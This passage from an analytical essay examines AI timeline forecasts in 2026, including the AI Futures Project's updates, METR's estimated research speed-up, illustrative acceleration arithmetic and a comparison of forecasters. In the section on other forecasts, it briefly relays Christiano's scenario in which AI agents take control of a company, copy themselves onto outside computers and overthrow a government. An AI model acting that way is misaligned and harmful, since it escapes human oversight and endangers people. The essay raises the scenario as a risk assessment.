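Some of the new model's inputs came from data and others were intuitive guesses. Lifland didn't fully trust the result, so he moved his own median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for unknown errors and data shortages.

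### What a faster pace does to a date

An example shows how much the assumptions about self-improvement matter. Suppose a milestone is four years away at the old pace of progress, and AI has just doubled that pace.

If the pace stays doubled, the milestone takes 4 / 2 = 2 years.

If the pace keeps doubling every year, it is 2 × 2^t times the old pace after *t* years. Adding up the progress made by time T gives

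2 × (2^T − 1) / ln 2 = 4

so 2^T ≈ 2.39 and T ≈ 1.25 years.

If the pace rises in the same way but can't exceed three times the old pace, it reaches that limit after log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.58 years. By then AI has made as much progress as it would have in about 1.44 years at the old pace. The remaining 2.56 years' worth of progress takes 2.56 / 3 ≈ 0.85 years, for a total of about 1.4 years.

These are invented scenarios, not forecasts. The same calculation for more distant milestones gives:

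| Distance at the old pace | Pace stays doubled | Pace doubles every year | Pace rises to three times the old one, then stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2 years | 1.25 years | 1.4 years |
| 8 years | 4 years | 1.9 years | 2.8 years |
| 20 years | 10 years | 3 years | 6.8 years |

Compared with a pace that stays doubled, continued acceleration brings the nearest milestone forward by only nine months but the farthest by seven years. People who nearly agree about when AI will automate research can therefore still disagree by years about when superintelligence will arrive.

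The table also shows that bottlenecks delay distant milestones more than near ones. Compared with unlimited acceleration, capping progress at three times the old pace delays the first milestone by about two months and the last by almost four years.

### How the forecasts moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project's dates moved earlier during 2026. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's (2026) *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. At that rate, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, with more data, they thought the pace was closer to 75%.

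*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April. Kokotajlo now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, and he reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at 80% reliability, from three years of work to one.

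As a rough example, suppose the 80% horizon starts at one hour and a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching three years then takes about 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate. Reaching one year takes about 11 doublings, or 44 months at the new rate. Together, the two changes make the forecast date about two years earlier, without including any effect from self-improvement.

By August, the team had grown unhappy with time horizons, since nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to automated coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods, which extrapolate AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. The team preferred the speed-up method. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up.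 The gain would have to rise from 1 to 19, which is about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028. The team's overall dates became only slightly earlier.

The large change in the forecasts came on 10 November, five days after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), everyone on the team expected a SAR to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the rest of the team, had given only a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029.

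The team calculated that AI alone had raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical rate. They used their newer model to reproduce the approximate trend in *AI 2027*, and that trend reached the same speedup in about April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. If the METR-based figure is right, AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario, though most other measures were still behind it in the summer.

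### Why the methods give different dates

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to predict when a SAR would arrive:

| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Linear extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolating how much AI's help grows with each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
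| Extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of the labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

The linear method assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent pace, with no further acceleration, and estimates when AI's research judgement will match that of the best human team. Even at that pace, the method predicts a SAR in 2027, in July if the inputs are treated as certain and in September if uncertainty about them is included.

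The labour uplift method starts from what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity. It gives the latest date, mid-2028, partly because it leaves out further acceleration from automation. Lifland and colleagues think the assumed exponential growth may be too slow, but that the staff may overstate their productivity. These errors would push the date in opposite directions, so mid-2028 isn't obviously too late.

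The filtered model gives the earliest date for two reasons. It allows automation to speed up research further, and the simulations that pass the filter usually start with AIs that are better at research. In the median passing simulation, AI's research taste already matched the median human researcher's in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's test, in which models made better decisions than researchers when the researchers had chosen badly, but rarely when they had chosen well.

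Lifland and colleagues also tried keeping only simulations in which AI's speed-up was 1.2-fold in May and 1.7-fold in November, which made the predicted dates later. Most simulations that reached 1.7 by November had been accelerating even faster than that, so the extra requirement removed many of the most extreme ones.

The team also cites a toy model by Davidson. If software alone can drive an intelligence explosion, the model predicts superintelligence in about a year, which implies a SAR sometime in 2027. This support is weaker than it looks because that assumption is one of the main points of disagreement.

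### Why did the model give this less than a 4% chance?

In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up overall progress at least 1.7-fold by November. The team considered changes to the model's inputs and structure, but its analysis was preliminary and it reached no firm conclusion about what had gone wrong.

The August inputs explain a good part of the surprise. Kokotajlo thought AI made programmers about twice as fast, a figure that would have risen to about 2.5 times by November. In Cotra's simple calculation, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of research labour and accounts for half of overall progress. Even if all research labour had become 2.5 times as fast, the overall pace would have risen by a factor of only (√2.5 + 1) / 2, or about 1.3. For the overall pace to rise by a factor of 1.7, research labour would have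 had to become nearly six times as fast.

The December revision had also lowered the model's estimate of how much partial automation would help research. Accounting for scarcer ideas and limited experiment compute was an improvement in principle. But if METR is right, the team's estimates of that help were still much too low.

It is also possible that the model was roughly right and the 1.7 figure is too high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR would report a speed-up this large 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Starting from a 4% chance, the chance that it is real would be

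(0.04 × 0.8) / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 25%

So anyone who trusted the model should have doubted the measurement. The team instead decided that the model was wrong, which is reasonable because many of its inputs were guesses. But the filtered model's February date should then also get less weight, because it comes from a small and unusual set of simulations in a model that had just failed a test.

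Tadepalli thinks the measurement is the weaker of the two. Under a standard formula for research output, a sevenfold uplift for each researcher would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was giving up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies only about a 1.3-fold uplift, which would speed up overall progress by 10–12%.

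This is a useful check because respondents judged a trade-off instead of estimating a multiple, and people tend to exaggerate multiples. However, they compared the newer model with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so the результат leaves out any help that GPT-5.2 already gave. The answers also come from a different company. Tadepalli himself expects the true uplift to be slightly higher than the survey implies.

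### Other forecasts, by milestone

People who seem to disagree about timelines are often forecasting different things. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes between when an AI can do all AI research, when it affects the physical world, and when people can no longer change the outcome. That last point could come before most people notice any change.

Paul Christiano's recent warnings are about AI taking control rather than when a particular capability will arrive. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) describes a scenario from Christiano's November interview, in which AI agents inside a company take control of it, copy themselves onto computers elsewhere and eventually overthrow the government. Christiano thinks this could plausibly happen within 6–12 months if self-improvement takes off, but stresses that the timing is highly uncertain. Forbes Australia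 reported that at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto the same month, he called the risk of a takeover within three years high.

In the table below, Shane Legg's forecast comes from a November report by Digg, and Demis Hassabis's from an October report in The Free Press Journal. Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses "Minimal AGI" to mean a system that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) defines superhuman AI as AI that surpasses people in every mental domain.

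| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Role of self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Superintelligence | Within a year, on a "naive" extrapolation | Acceleration compounds |
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | Probably 2027 | AI's help keeps growing |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Small differences in acceleration could move the date a lot |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% | Not specified |
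| Linch | Superhuman AI | As early as 2028 or 2029 | One doubling of the pace, with no further acceleration |
| Hassabis | AGI | Two to three years | Not specified |
| Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | Automated researchers find better ways to learn |

Legg's November estimate is somewhat higher than his old one. In 2001 he gave a 50% chance of human-level AGI by 2028, and he still held that view in late 2025, according to the AI Futures Project. That is impressive for a prediction made before modern deep learning, but it also means the 2028 date didn't come from evidence about self-improvement. Hassabis's forecast is harder to interpret. He gives even odds that AGI still needs one or two big ideas, so he presumably expects people or AI to find them quickly.

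Linch's row is the most useful for separating the assumptions. If doubling the pace once could bring superhuman AI as early as 2028 or 2029, forecasting it for the late 2020s doesn't require assuming an intelligence explosion, though forecasting superintelligence in 2027 generally does. Davidson drew a similar distinction in response to METR's report and is less bullish about an explosion than the AI Futures Project.

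Mowshowitz thinks that, without a deliberate slowdown, it would be surprising but not shocking if nobody had come close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default when it is only a possibility.

Forecasts by larger groups were made earlier and mostly predict later dates. In late 2025, a combined forecast from the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. Answers to the 2023 survey of AI academics depended so heavily on the wording that the survey mainly shows that most respondents hadn't thought the question through.

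A study by METR (2025) is more informative because its forecasters answered questions directly about self-improvement. They first estimated the chance that growth in effective compute would triple, then estimated it again assuming that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The median estimate rose from 20% to 20.5% among experts and from 8% to 18% among superforecasters.

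Both groups thought that even if AI became better than people at month-long research, it probably wouldn't triple the pace of progress. They may have expected chips or other inputs to limit research. The speed-up METR later found at Anthropic came well before AI could beat researchers at projects of that length, though this doesn't refute the groups' view.

The track record gives some reason to trust the faster forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated it the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

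That record covers short-term predictions from a period when trends mostly continued, so it is weaker evidence about whether progress will keep accelerating. Leaders can also be wrong about larger milestones. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* called Anthropic's forecast unlikely to come true. That doubt looks justified now that early 2027 is only weeks away and people still direct the company's research.

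Some people still expect the change to take decades. Astral Codex Ten puts the usual range of AGI forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and finds that later dates come mostly from people who think existing methods will fail. Others, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, expect AI's effects on the economy to take decades because organisations change slowly, which could be true even if a SAR arrived next year. Forecasters who expect AGI early have also allowed for very late dates. In December 2025, Lifland's 90th percentile was 2085, and Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance that AGI still wouldn't exist in 2050.

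### Which assumptions move the date most?

For the arrival of transformative AI, the assumptions rank roughly as follows, starting with the one that can move the date furthest.

1. Existing methods are enough. If they aren't, the date depends on a discovery and could move by decades. Automated researchers might shorten the wait, but only if today's methods can produce researchers good enough to find what is missing.

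2. Nobody deliberately slows development. A slowdown could last for months or decades, and its length is a political choice, so trends in AI can't predict it.

3. Skill at AI research carries over to other work. This hardly affects the date of a SAR, but it could add years to the date of a TED-AI. As Tadepalli points out, METR's evidence is about automating AI research and doesn't show how easily the resulting systems would learn jobs for which data is scarce.

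4. AI has sped up progress as much as METR estimates, and will speed it up further. In the illustration, if the pace stayed constant, the four-year milestone would take about 3.1 years at the low end of METR's range (1.3 times the old pace) and 1.3 years at the high end (3 times). Whether the pace keeps doubling matters less for that milestone (nine months), but for the 20-year one it makes a difference of seven years.

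5. Chips and staff keep growing as before. Slower growth added about a year to the AI Futures Project's date in December 2025. A compute slowdown late in the decade would matter much less if AI reached these milestones before it began.

The fourth assumption is probably the most uncertain for people who already accept the first. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest unknowns in his forecast. Nobody has observed research with far more talent than computing power, and he thinks progress under those conditions could stall or speed up sharply.

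The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and this assumption matters most for how we should read the dates. The team is calling for a slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A two-year pause that began now and stopped all progress would delay a SAR by more than the gap of about 16 months between the earliest and latest dates in the team's table. A real pause might have less effect, because companies could keep building data centres or improving their methods in secret.

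The length of the delay also depends on when the slowdown happens. In the illustration where the pace doubles every year, returning to the old pace immediately would delay the four-year milestone by 2.75 years. Returning to it a year later would delay the milestone by only about ten months, because AI would already have made almost three-quarters of the progress needed.
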